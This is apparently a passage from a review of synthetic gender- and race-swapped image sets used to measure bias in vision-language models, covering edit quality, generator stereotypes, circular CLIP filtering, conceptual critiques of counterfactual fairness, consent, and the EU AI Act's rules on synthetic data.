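For SocialCounterfactuals, Howard and colleagues checked 1,200 images, 100 for each combination of race and gender. They drew this sample after the first two filters, so the 90.8% share of correct images does not describe Stable Diffusion's raw output. In 5.2% of the images, they could not tell the person's gender, usually because the person faced away. Another 2.2% failed to show a woman as intended, and 0.8% failed to show a man. In the remaining errors, the person was out of frame or out of focus. Of the 27 images that failed to show a woman, 12 were meant to show Middle Eastern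 women, while no image of a Middle Eastern man failed in this way. After the last filter, 99% of the images of men and 96% of the images of women were correct.

Errors of this size do little harm to a measurement. If a share *a* of the images labelled "man" show women, and a share *b* of those labelled "woman" show men, then

measured difference = (1 − *a* − *b*) · true difference

If 4.5% of the images on each side of the comparison are wrong, as the CLIP check of GenSynth implies, the measured difference is 9% too small. Changes to other parts of the image are a more serious problem, and these accuracy figures do not measure them.

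### What else changes with the person

Hirota and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare 300 original photographs with inpainted versions. The workers judged whether the objects that the person held or stood near were similar, and whether the colours of those objects were. They chose a skin tone for the original and for the new person from a standard scale, and a match meant the same choice for both. For gender, they filled the gap in a sentence such as "A ____ with a dog". The table gives the percentage of matches, depending on how the researchers chose among the 30 versions of each photograph:

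| Choice of version | Objects | Colours | Skin tone | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 9 | 7 | 18 | 94 |
| Best prompt score | 32 | 46 | 26 | 97 |
| Best object score | 36 | 43 | 25 | 95 |
| Best colour score | 52 | 50 | 30 | 95 |
| Best on all three scores | 57 | 46 | 29 | 95 |

Gender was right in 94% of the randomly chosen images, but their objects matched in only 9%. An image can therefore pass a gender check even when almost everything near the person has changed. The three filters together raised the object figure to 57%, and the colour score alone produced most of that increase. The prompt score raised the colour figure from 7% to 46%, even though it does not compare colours. Many of the randomly chosen images were probably so badly drawn that workers rejected them on every criterion.

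Even with all the filters on, objects differed in 43% of the images, colours in 54% and skin tone in 71%. The claim that only the person's gender was altered therefore holds for the scene outside the mask, but is false for most of these images if it includes everything in and around the edited region.

The skin-tone figure probably makes the images look worse than they are. Two people rating the same photograph will often choose neighbouring shades rather than the same one, and Hirota and colleagues do not report how often that happened. Without that rate, readers can't tell how much of the 71% comes from the generator and how much from the raters.

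The workers also compared each new image with the original, but a contrast set needs the man's version to match the woman's. If both versions lose the skateboard, they still match. If each version keeps its objects with probability 0.57, independently of the other, both keep them in 32% of pairs, both lose them in 18%, and only one keeps them in 49%. The real share of mismatched pairs is probably lower, because the two versions fill similar gaps in the same scene and will tend to keep or lose objects together.

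Mismatches unrelated to gender add noise, which averages out over many pairs. But if the generator leaves out ties when it draws women, or handbags when it draws men, the mismatches create a new bias. The published ratings do not separate men from women, so readers cannot tell which happened.

Hirota and colleagues report that an object detector had an average precision of 32.0 on real images and 32.3 on synthetic ones. The similar scores are somewhat reassuring, but they had used the same detector to choose the synthetic images, so it was likely to do well on them.

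Narrower edits change less, and the editor in FOCUS was told to alter mainly the face. Chen and colleagues had a model label every expression as smiling, neutral or serious. In 12.1% of the images, the expression differed from the most common one among the versions of that photograph. A smile could easily affect which person a model would choose to ask for directions, so the researchers repeated that comparison without those images. The ranking of groups hardly changed (a correlation of 0.94 with the full results).

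### Models that recognise generated pixels

The traces an image generator leaves can affect a model even when they are invisible. Hirota and colleagues suspected that models trained on their augmented set, which adds generated people to real photographs, had learned to treat these traces as a sign of a woman. To test this, they repainted a small, randomly chosen body part, such as the head or a hand, on each person in the COCO test photographs. They outlined the part with an automatic segmentation tool and had the inpainting model redraw it, using the photograph's caption as the prompt. The photographs still showed the same people, with 2.3 men for every woman, so a model's predictions should have stayed about the same.

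The table shows the number of times each model predicted a man for every time it predicted a woman, before and after the repainting:

| Training data | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ClipCap | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 3.5 → 3.0 | 3.1 → 2.6 | 2.3 → 2.5 | 2.3 → 2.4 |
| Augmented set | 3.7 → 1.5 | 3.2 → 0.6 | 2.5 → 0.8 | 2.3 → 1.8 |
| Fully synthetic set | 1.9 → 1.8 | 2.1 → 2.0 | 1.7 → 1.6 | 1.8 → 1.7 |

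After training on the augmented set, Swin-T predicted a woman for about 24% of the untouched photographs and 62% of the repainted ones. The true share was 30% in both. Predictions from models trained only on real photographs also shifted a little, perhaps because repainting a head can remove cues such as short hair. Those shifts are far too small to explain the shifts in models trained on the augmented set, except perhaps for BLIP-2, which changed least.

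An invented example shows how the shortcut arises. Take 100 photographs of skateboarders, 95 of them men, and add a generated person of the other gender for each:

| Skateboarders | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 95 | 5 |
| Generated | 5 | 95 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The numbers of male and female skateboarders are now equal, so the skateboard no longer predicts gender. But a model that can tell real pixels from generated ones can label the real skateboarders as men and the generated ones as women, and be right 95% of the time. On ordinary photographs, which contain no traces of generation, the model will label skateboarders as men, as it would have done without the added images. The shortcut is strongest for the activities that were most unequal to begin with, because these need the most generated people of one gender.

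In the fully synthetic set, all 100 men and all 100 women are generated, so the generator's traces no longer help a model predict gender, provided they are the same on men as on women. If the generator draws women with smoother skin, for instance, a model can use that difference to predict gender.

### Stereotypes that the generator adds

Smith and colleagues warn that InstructPix2Pix may produce pink clothes when prompted with "more feminine" and beards when prompted with "more masculine". They also found that some of its output was sexual or otherwise unsuitable, but they do not say how often either problem occurred. Howard and colleagues' filter for unsuitable images discarded between 0.9% and 2.7% of the sets that reached it, depending on the attributes.

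Howard and colleagues also describe stereotypes that no filter was designed to remove. Most of the computer programmers they looked at wore glasses, and farmers of every race had darker skin than people in other jobs. For "football player", Stable Diffusion drew American football when the person was White, Black or Latino, and soccer when the person was Indian, Asian or Middle Eastern. A search model that ranks White players above Indian ones in such a set may do so only because it associates the word "football" with helmets. The researchers left out religion because Stable Diffusion showed differences in religion mainly by changing the person's race, which made it impossible to vary religion alone.

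Newer systems draw better pictures but still reproduce stereotypes. Seo and colleagues gave two recent editors a picture of a man and a picture of a woman along with each of 50 occupation prompts that did not specify gender. FLUX.2-dev gave the person the stereotypical gender 84% of the time and Qwen-Image-Edit 86%, compared with about 50% expected from an unbiased choice. In their main experiment, the editors visibly changed the race of 14% of Indian people and 1% of White people without being instructed to. Describing the person's features in the prompt reduced these changes, but the editors then carried out the requested edit less fully, scoring 0.43 points lower on a five-point scale.

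Using a different generator may not help. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), four generators shared some defaults, including a male politician, a thin woman trying on a dress and a Western pub. Other defaults differ between systems. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) collected 3,200 images from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using prompts that did not mention gender. Google's model drew mostly women whatever the wording. OpenAI's drew mostly men, though the proportion varied widely between prompts.

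Naming the gender in the prompt avoids these defaults but can change other things in the picture. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) tested five generators on eight everyday objects, with and without an age, gender or ethnic group in the prompt. GPT Image-1's images differed from those for the plain prompt by a score of 0.24 to 0.39, depending on the group named. If prompts for "a woman's car" and "a man's car" produce different cars, a contrast set made from them varies the car as well as the owner's gender.

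The objects in a scene can also affect how a model draws people. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025), words such as "pink" and "child" made a diffusion model more likely to draw women. Such associations therefore work against an inpainting model when it adds a man to a scene with those words in its caption, and the man may look less convincing.

Some image generators first pass the user's prompt to a language model, which adds details. In an example from *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), "a cab driver" becomes an experienced man with a weathered face and a worn leather jacket. Two prompts that differ in one word may therefore produce images based on quite different descriptions. Researchers can avoid this by switching off the expansion, where the system allows it, or by editing an existing image.

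### Filtering with CLIP and then testing CLIP

Smith and colleagues used CLIP to filter GenSynth and check its quality, and then used GenSynth to measure CLIP's bias. Two of the three filters Howard and colleagues used also depend on CLIP, which was one of the models they tested. This is circular, because CLIP's outputs partly determined which images were used to test it.

The circularity can distort the result in either direction. Howard and colleagues required every image to have a similarity of at least 0.2 with its caption. Suppose CLIP gives a male plumber a similarity of 0.24 and the matching female plumber 0.19. The filter then discards the whole set, and the test loses a case in which CLIP scored the two differently. Sets in which CLIP scores everyone alike are more likely to survive, so CLIP will look less biased than it is. But a filter that requires CLIP to classify the person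 as a woman favours images of women with, say, long hair and makeup. Such images may also trigger CLIP's stereotypes more strongly, which would make it look more biased.

In Howard and colleagues' tests, the two least skewed models were CLIP and FLAVA. FLAVA played no part in the filtering, so a model can do well on these images without the advantage CLIP had from being used to filter them. The researchers also found similar results before and after applying the filter that checks whether CLIP recognises each person's attributes. But in both cases the images had already passed the similarity filter, which removed 87% of the sets that vary race and gender.

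A more direct comparison comes from Smith and colleagues, who filtered their edits a second time with DINO, a network trained without captions:

| Filter | Scenes kept | Gender correct according to CLIP (%) | CLIP's MaxSkew@25 | CLIP's MaxSkew@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 3,973 | 95.5 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| DINO | 571 | 87.4 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

With the DINO filter, CLIP's MaxSkew@25 is about what a random ranking would score (0.14). Filtering with CLIP may therefore have selected images that bring out CLIP's bias. The lower gender accuracy fits this explanation, although the DINO filter also had a looser threshold for gender.

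The size of the set could equally explain the drop. If only ten scenes show skateboarding, a good search model will return all twenty versions among its first 25 results, ten men and ten women, however strongly it is biased towards men. Measuring CLIP on 571 scenes drawn at random from the larger set would show whether size explains the drop, but Smith and colleagues do not report doing this. Their finding that the five search models score almost the same as each other does hold with both filters.

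Howard and colleagues are right that people could not have checked all 5.4 million generated images, but people could check those that remain after filtering. Hirota and colleagues paid their crowd workers seven cents per task. At that price, one rating for every image would cost about $560 for GenSynth and $12,000 for SocialCounterfactuals.

FOCUS has a milder version of the same problem. It used one of Google's Gemini models to edit the images and included another among the models it tested. If the two share training data, the edited faces may match the second model's learned associations with each group unusually well.

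### How much of the data can be edited

Most photographs never reach a contrast set. GenSynth began with COCO's training photographs:

| Stage | Photographs | Share of COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All training photographs | 118,287 | 100 |
| Captions specify one gender | 42,322 | 35.8 |
| Exactly one person as well | 11,541 | 9.8 |
| Usable edits for both genders | 3,973 | 3.4 |

Allowing only one person per image removes 73% of the photographs whose captions specify a gender. GenSynth therefore does not test how models treat people shown together, such as a doctor and a patient. In VisoGender's real photographs, CLIP did worst on pairs of a man and a woman.

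Hirota and colleagues' method accepts photographs of several people but replaces only the person who appears largest, and sometimes the second largest. Most people in a crowd photograph are therefore unchanged, even in the fully synthetic set.

SocialCounterfactuals kept 170,832 of 5,408,000 images, or 3.2%. Losses rise quickly with the number of images in a set. If each image had an independent 80% chance of passing, all the images in a set of 12 would pass 7% of the time, and all those in a set of 30 would pass 0.1% of the time. In practice, 7.6% of the sets that vary race and gender were kept, compared with 0.8% of those that vary race and physical characteristics, which need 30 images each.

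Only 158 of the 260 occupations remain, and the losses are not random. Stable Diffusion generated no men in the samples of midwives and maids that the researchers examined, and neither occupation is in the final list. Plumbers are missing from VisoGender for a similar reason. A test may leave out the jobs where bias is strongest, whether researchers collect the pictures or generate them.

Very little pretraining data has been edited this way. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, over 2,000 times as many as SocialCounterfactuals contains. Computing power may not be the main obstacle to editing more. Hirota and colleagues made 60 versions of each photograph, which took 72 hours on six graphics processors. If that covers all 28,487 COCO photographs in their training set, editing the 107.5 million images of people in LAION-400M at the same rate would take about 1.6 million processor-hours,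 or just over two months on 1,000 processors.

Quality is harder to maintain at scale. About two thirds of GenSynth's candidates failed, even though they were photographs of one person with captions written for the purpose. Web images are more varied, and their captions often contain names. Swapping "he" for "she" does not produce a sensible caption for a picture of a well-known footballer.

### Photographs taken with consent

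Researchers can instead use real photographs collected for the purpose. The leading example is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI released in 2025. It has about 10,000 photographs of nearly 2,000 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants agreed to this use of their pictures, received payment and can withdraw. They also reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry, so researchers do not have to guess these from appearance.

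FHIBE contains no stereotypes from an image generator and needs no CLIP-based filter. But its photographs, like other real photographs, are not matched, so a difference in a model's output may come from clothes, pose or surroundings. Researchers can compare participants with similar backgrounds, and they can adjust for differences they have labelled but not for others. FHIBE is also far too small to replace the data that models are trained on.

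FHIBE can show whether a system makes more mistakes for some real people than for others, while a contrast set can show whether changing the person in a given scene changes the output. Because FHIBE's labels come from the people pictured, researchers can also count how often a model guesses someone's gender wrong. They can't do this with synthetic images, because a generated person has no gender beyond what viewers perceive.

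## Arguments about what a gender or race swap can show

Better editors could remove most of the unwanted changes that raters have found in synthetic images, but even a perfect edit would leave open what the comparison means. The case for contrast sets rests on three premises, which the researchers who build them seldom spell out:

1. An editor can change a person's perceived gender or race and nothing else.
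2. The things that stay the same, such as the room and the objects in it, have nothing to do with gender or race.
3. A fair model responds to both images in the same way.

Abdel Magid and colleagues come closest to stating the premise about the scene when they argue that clothing and surroundings, not the body, identify a doctor. Smith and colleagues state a version of the premise about fairness. They hold that a search for an activity such as dancing, skateboarding or laughing should give men and women an equal chance of appearing if it does not mention gender.

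### What a gender or a race consists of

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments and arose overall because women applied more often to the most competitive ones. A standard causal analysis treats sex as affecting admission both directly and through the choice of department. To isolate the direct effect, the analyst imagines that everyone applies to the maths department and changes only the sex stated on the form. A gender swap follows the same logic by keeping the scene fixed and changing only the person's gender.

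The calculation assumes modularity, meaning that an analyst can change one causal link without affecting the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumption fails for social categories, using Catholicism as an example. Attending Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what being Catholic is, not effects of some separate property. If all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would mean something different, so a comparison in that imagined world would not measure the effect of being Catholic in this one. They argue that the association of maths with men is likewise part of what being a man or a woman means in our society.

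They use another example to show why this matters morally. An admissions officer might reject people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. That would be irrational and unkind, but not discrimination in the usual sense, because earlobes make no difference to how people live. Rejecting women is a different kind of wrong because so many other practices also sort people by sex. An analysis that isolates the effect of sex from those practices leaves out the reason for caring about that effect.

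Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what exactly would be different about a rejected applicant, Nora, in the claim that she would have got in if she had not been Latina. They compare three accounts of race. On the biological account, which they regard as scientifically outdated, race consists of inherited features such as skin colour and hair texture, so editing these features in a photograph changes the person's race. Sceptics hold that races do not exist, so there is nothing to change. Social constructivists hold that race also depends on history and on relations of power between groups, which editing a photograph cannot change.

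Critics also object that it is unclear how much else should change when a person's gender or race is swapped. Philosophers often judge a claim about what would have happened by considering the possible worlds most similar to the actual one. But "similar" is vague, and different interpretations of it can make the same claim true or false. If Nora, a Latina woman, were not Latina, would she have the same name, school and neighbourhood? In a contrast set, everything outside the edited region stays the same, so the choice of region settles such questions, although researchers usually make that choice for technical reasons.

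### A teacher in a headscarf

Suppose a researcher has a photograph of a teacher in a headscarf and wants the same scene with a man. Abdel Magid and colleagues' method would repaint her face and leave the headscarf. Hirota and colleagues' method would redraw the whole person from a caption such as "a man teaching a class", and the headscarf would probably disappear. Keeping the headscarf puts a man in a garment that few men wear. Removing it changes a sign of religion as well as gender. Replacing it with a man's skullcap keeps a sign of religion, but people associate different things with a skullcap than with a headscarf.

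None of these is clearly the version in which only the person changed, because the headscarf is both an item of clothing and, for many women who wear it, part of practising their religion. The choice can also decide the result. Here are invented estimates from a model that judges how likely each person is to be the head of the school:

| | With headscarf | Without headscarf |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 20% | 34% |
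| Man | 21% | 36% |

The model's estimates for the original woman, who wears a headscarf, and a bareheaded man differ by 16 points. When both wear the headscarf, the gap is 1 point, so the model seems almost unbiased. A gender swap that keeps the headscarf cannot detect that the model lowers its estimate by about 14 points for a garment worn almost entirely by women. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument implies that a response to the headscarf may itself be a response to gender and religion.

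The assumption that the scene is irrelevant has a similar weakness when researchers vary nationality. Abdel Magid and colleagues point out that doctors' clothing and equipment can differ between cultures. If an editor changes an American doctor into a Nigerian one and keeps everything else, the new image shows a Nigerian doctor in an American hospital. A model that rates this image as less typical of doctors may be responding to the combination of nationality and setting.

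### Measuring the response to appearance

One reply to these objections is that a swap needs to change only how a person appears. In audit studies of employers, for example, researchers send out matched job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, which suggests a certain race or gender, and count the invitations to interview. The researchers don't need to settle what race is to learn whether employers respond to the name.

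According to Kasirzadeh and Smart, the computer scientist Matt Kusner and colleagues made a similar reply in defence of counterfactual fairness, a definition they had proposed in 2017. Take a person from group *a* with characteristics *x*. A prediction *Ŷ* is fair to that person if, for every outcome *y* and every other group *a*′,

P(*Ŷ*(*a*) = *y* | *x*, *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*a*′) = *y* | *x*, *a*)

where *Ŷ*(*a*′) is the prediction the same person would have received as a member of group *a*′. Kusner and colleagues argued that experiments can vary perceived race even if they cannot vary race itself. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this, on the grounds that people do not share a single perception of race, so the researcher must first say what race is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann likewise think that most interpretations of audit studies rest on the mistake they describe.

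For vision-language models, the reply seems right as long as the conclusion stays narrow. A model that receives only a photograph has no access to the person's ancestry or upbringing, and researchers don't need a theory of race to test whether changing certain pixels changes the model's output. If people perceive race differently, researchers should report whose perception they used, but they can still run the experiment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one could tell a decision-maker that a candidate is Catholic but rejects papal infallibility, and observe the decision. They deny only that this isolates the effect of Catholicism.

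A swap can therefore support a claim such as "this model recommends a lower salary when the face looks like a woman's". It cannot establish that a model is free of gender bias, because the model may still penalise clothes or activities that the researchers kept the same in both images. A swap also cannot show on its own that a difference is wrong. Mirroring a photograph changed many of the salary answers in Chen and colleagues' tests, and nobody would call that discrimination. We object more to a consistent gap between men and women because of what we know about how society treats them.

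Kasirzadeh and Smart list questions for researchers to answer before using counterfactual tests, but do not call for an end to the tests. The questions include which account of race the researchers adopt, whom they consulted about it, why they keep almost everything else about a person fixed, and whether these choices could cause harm. Researchers who build a contrast set could answer several of these questions by stating which visible features they changed and why they kept the others.

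### Equal treatment and equal results

The premise that a fair model gives the same response to both images does not hold for every task. Kasirzadeh and Smart note that medical researchers sometimes consider it acceptable to use race or gender, for example in work on prostate cancer screening. A model that recommends screening should not treat all patients alike. The premise is much more plausible for a model that recommends salaries.

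In image search, equal treatment could mean that matched images get equal scores or that men and women get equal shares of the results. These are different goals. Suppose a collection has 1,000 equally relevant photographs of nurses, 700 of women and 300 of men. For the query "a nurse", a model that ignores gender will return on average 14 women and 6 men in its first 20 results. The table shows MaxSkew for this result, which compares each gender's actual share with a desired share. The desired shares, including the workforce figure, are illustrative.

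| Target | Desired result | MaxSkew | Over-represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collection's own shares | 14 women, 6 men | 0 | Neither |
| Equal shares | 10 women, 10 men | 0.34 | Women |
| Workforce shares, if 90% of nurses are women | 18 women, 2 men | 1.10 | Men |
| Shares for a campaign to recruit men | 8 women, 12 men | 0.56 | Women |

The same ranking is unbiased, biased towards women or biased towards men, depending on the target shares. The size of the score can also mislead. The ranking is four photographs away from both equal shares and workforce shares, but its score is more than three times as high when workforce shares are the target, because the score rises steeply when a group's target share is small.

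The model has to take gender into account to reach any target other than the collection's own shares. For equal shares, each photograph of a man must have a 1 in 30 chance of appearing, and each photograph of a woman a 1 in 70 chance. For workforce shares, each photograph of a woman must be almost four times as likely to appear as each photograph of a man. The model can score matched images equally and also return equal shares of men and women only if the collection is balanced, as a contrast set is.

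Smith and colleagues use both ideas of fairness, since they call for equal chances but set the desired share in MaxSkew to each gender's share of the dataset. In GenSynth, the desired share is one half under both standards. On COCO's validation photographs, a search for skateboarding that returned about 70% men would get a perfect MaxSkew score because it would match the dataset's share.

Equal shares need no statistics and show users that anyone can do a job, but they misinform someone who wants to know who does it. They are also harder to justify for race. With the six races in SocialCounterfactuals, each would get a sixth of the results, which is unlikely to match the population of any country. Workforce shares are more accurate, but researchers have to choose a country and a year, and the results will reproduce any discrimination that shaped the workforce. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make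 a related point about maths, whose association with men is what people working against discrimination are trying to change.

The best gender shares in search results depend on the user's task, which a search engine can rarely determine. The query "a nurse" could come from a recruiter, a newspaper editor or someone studying the workforce. Equal shares are probably a sensible default for skateboarding, where nothing in the query depends on gender, but they are harder to defend when the user wants an accurate picture of an occupation.

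### Scenes that a swap would falsify

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that equal numbers of men and women may be the wrong aim for pictures of pregnancy or breastfeeding. They also warn against confusing biological sex with gender identity. Some trans men become pregnant, so a picture of a pregnant man can be realistic, but a model that ranks women higher for "a pregnant person" is not relying on a mere stereotype.

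They also mention edits that conflict with historical fact. An image showing two women at the first Moon landing would be false, as would a photograph of a racially segregated school with one child's race changed. Checking whether the caption is still true catches only some of these edits. "Children sitting at their desks" would still describe the school photograph, although the edit would have removed the segregation it documents. The GenSynth filter would also miss this edit, since it checks only whether the person looks realistic and has the intended gender.

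Someone therefore has to decide which scenes to leave out. But if researchers dropped every activity that one gender dominates, they would lose the cases where they most need to test for bias.

### Two genders and fixed lists of races

Smith and colleagues tried to avoid dividing people into men and women by asking the image editor for more "masculine" or "feminine" versions of a person. The edits were often unusable, which they attribute to biases in generative models, so they relied mainly on "man" and "woman". Like Girrbach and colleagues, they acknowledge that these binary labels risk erasing non-binary people.

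Better edits would not have solved this problem, because the filter also assumes two genders. It keeps an edited image only if most of the image's nearest neighbours have the intended gender. A person whom viewers could not readily classify would probably have about as many male neighbours as female ones, so the image could fail whichever gender the researchers intended. The method therefore selects people who clearly look like men or women.

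Racial categories cause similar problems. Howard and colleagues used separate categories for Indian and Asian people, while Chen and colleagues used a single "Asian" category, so their results are hard to compare. Neither list has a category for people of mixed heritage. Hirota and colleagues divided skin tone into lighter and darker, and left combinations of gender and skin tone for later work.

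Abdel Magid and colleagues used descriptions such as nationality and skin colour instead of a list of races. They write that fixed categories cannot capture gender, race or nationality, and that people must identify their own, but their prompts use either "man" or "woman". They retrain CLIP with neutral captions that omit these words, but the images still depend on what the generator draws for a word like "Nigerian", and they concede that such generators rely on stereotypes.

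They suggest that future work could gradually vary features such as skin tone or facial hair. This would avoid part of the problem of defining race but would not solve it. A researcher who darkens skin in five steps can report how a model responds to skin tone without claiming to have changed anyone's race.

### Consent to being edited

Hirota and colleagues chose inpainting over editing partly because of consent. When InstructPix2Pix edits a photo of a man to show a woman, the new image may keep his pose, his build and the kitchen he was standing in. People who know him might recognise the picture, and he might object to it. Hirota and colleagues argue that painting over the whole person respects both privacy and consent.

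The argument is stronger for privacy than for consent. Inpainting removes the main person from the finished picture, but the picture may still show that person's home and belongings, as well as bystanders too small for the method to replace. The augmented set also keeps every original photograph, and the researchers use these photographs without asking the people in them. Abdel Magid and colleagues generate the whole scene, so they do not need to start from a photograph of a real person. But developers trained image generators such as Stable Diffusion on photographs from the web, also without asking the people in them.

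Protecting the person photographed can also weaken the test, because the most controlled comparison changes only the face and leaves most of a real person in the picture. Researchers could resolve this conflict by asking people for permission to edit their pictures, but this would be slow and expensive for a large training set.

### Synthetic data in the EU AI Act

EU law requires developers to consider synthetic data before they use sensitive information about real people to correct bias. Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act set out this rule. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph and moved the rule to a new Article 4a, with the same safeguards and a wider scope. The full text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

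Under Article 4a, the provider of a high-risk AI system may use special categories of personal data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider may not use them if "other data, including synthetic or anonymised data" would be effective. It must also restrict access to the data, delete them once it has corrected the bias or earlier, and record why other data would not have been enough.

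The new Article 4a extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems and models. They must meet the same conditions, and the bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The article does not require them to look for bias. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026, while the change was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited.

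The move also changed when the rule applies. Article 10 is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, which the EU postponed to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Because Article 4a is in a chapter that already applied, it appears to have taken effect when the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The move was partly meant to let providers work on bias before the high-risk requirements begin.

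Special categories include racial or ethnic origin, religious belief and health, but not gender, so the rule matters more for a race swap than for a gender swap. A company that wants to use applicants' real ethnicity to check a recruitment tool would have to explain why synthetic data, such as a contrast set, would not be enough. It may be able to do so, since a contrast set cannot show how often the tool makes mistakes about real applicants. Article 4a does not specify how good synthetic data must be before a company has to rely on them.

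An edited photograph is probably still personal data if people could recognise the person in it from the body, the clothes or the room. An image made entirely by a generator is less likely to be personal data.
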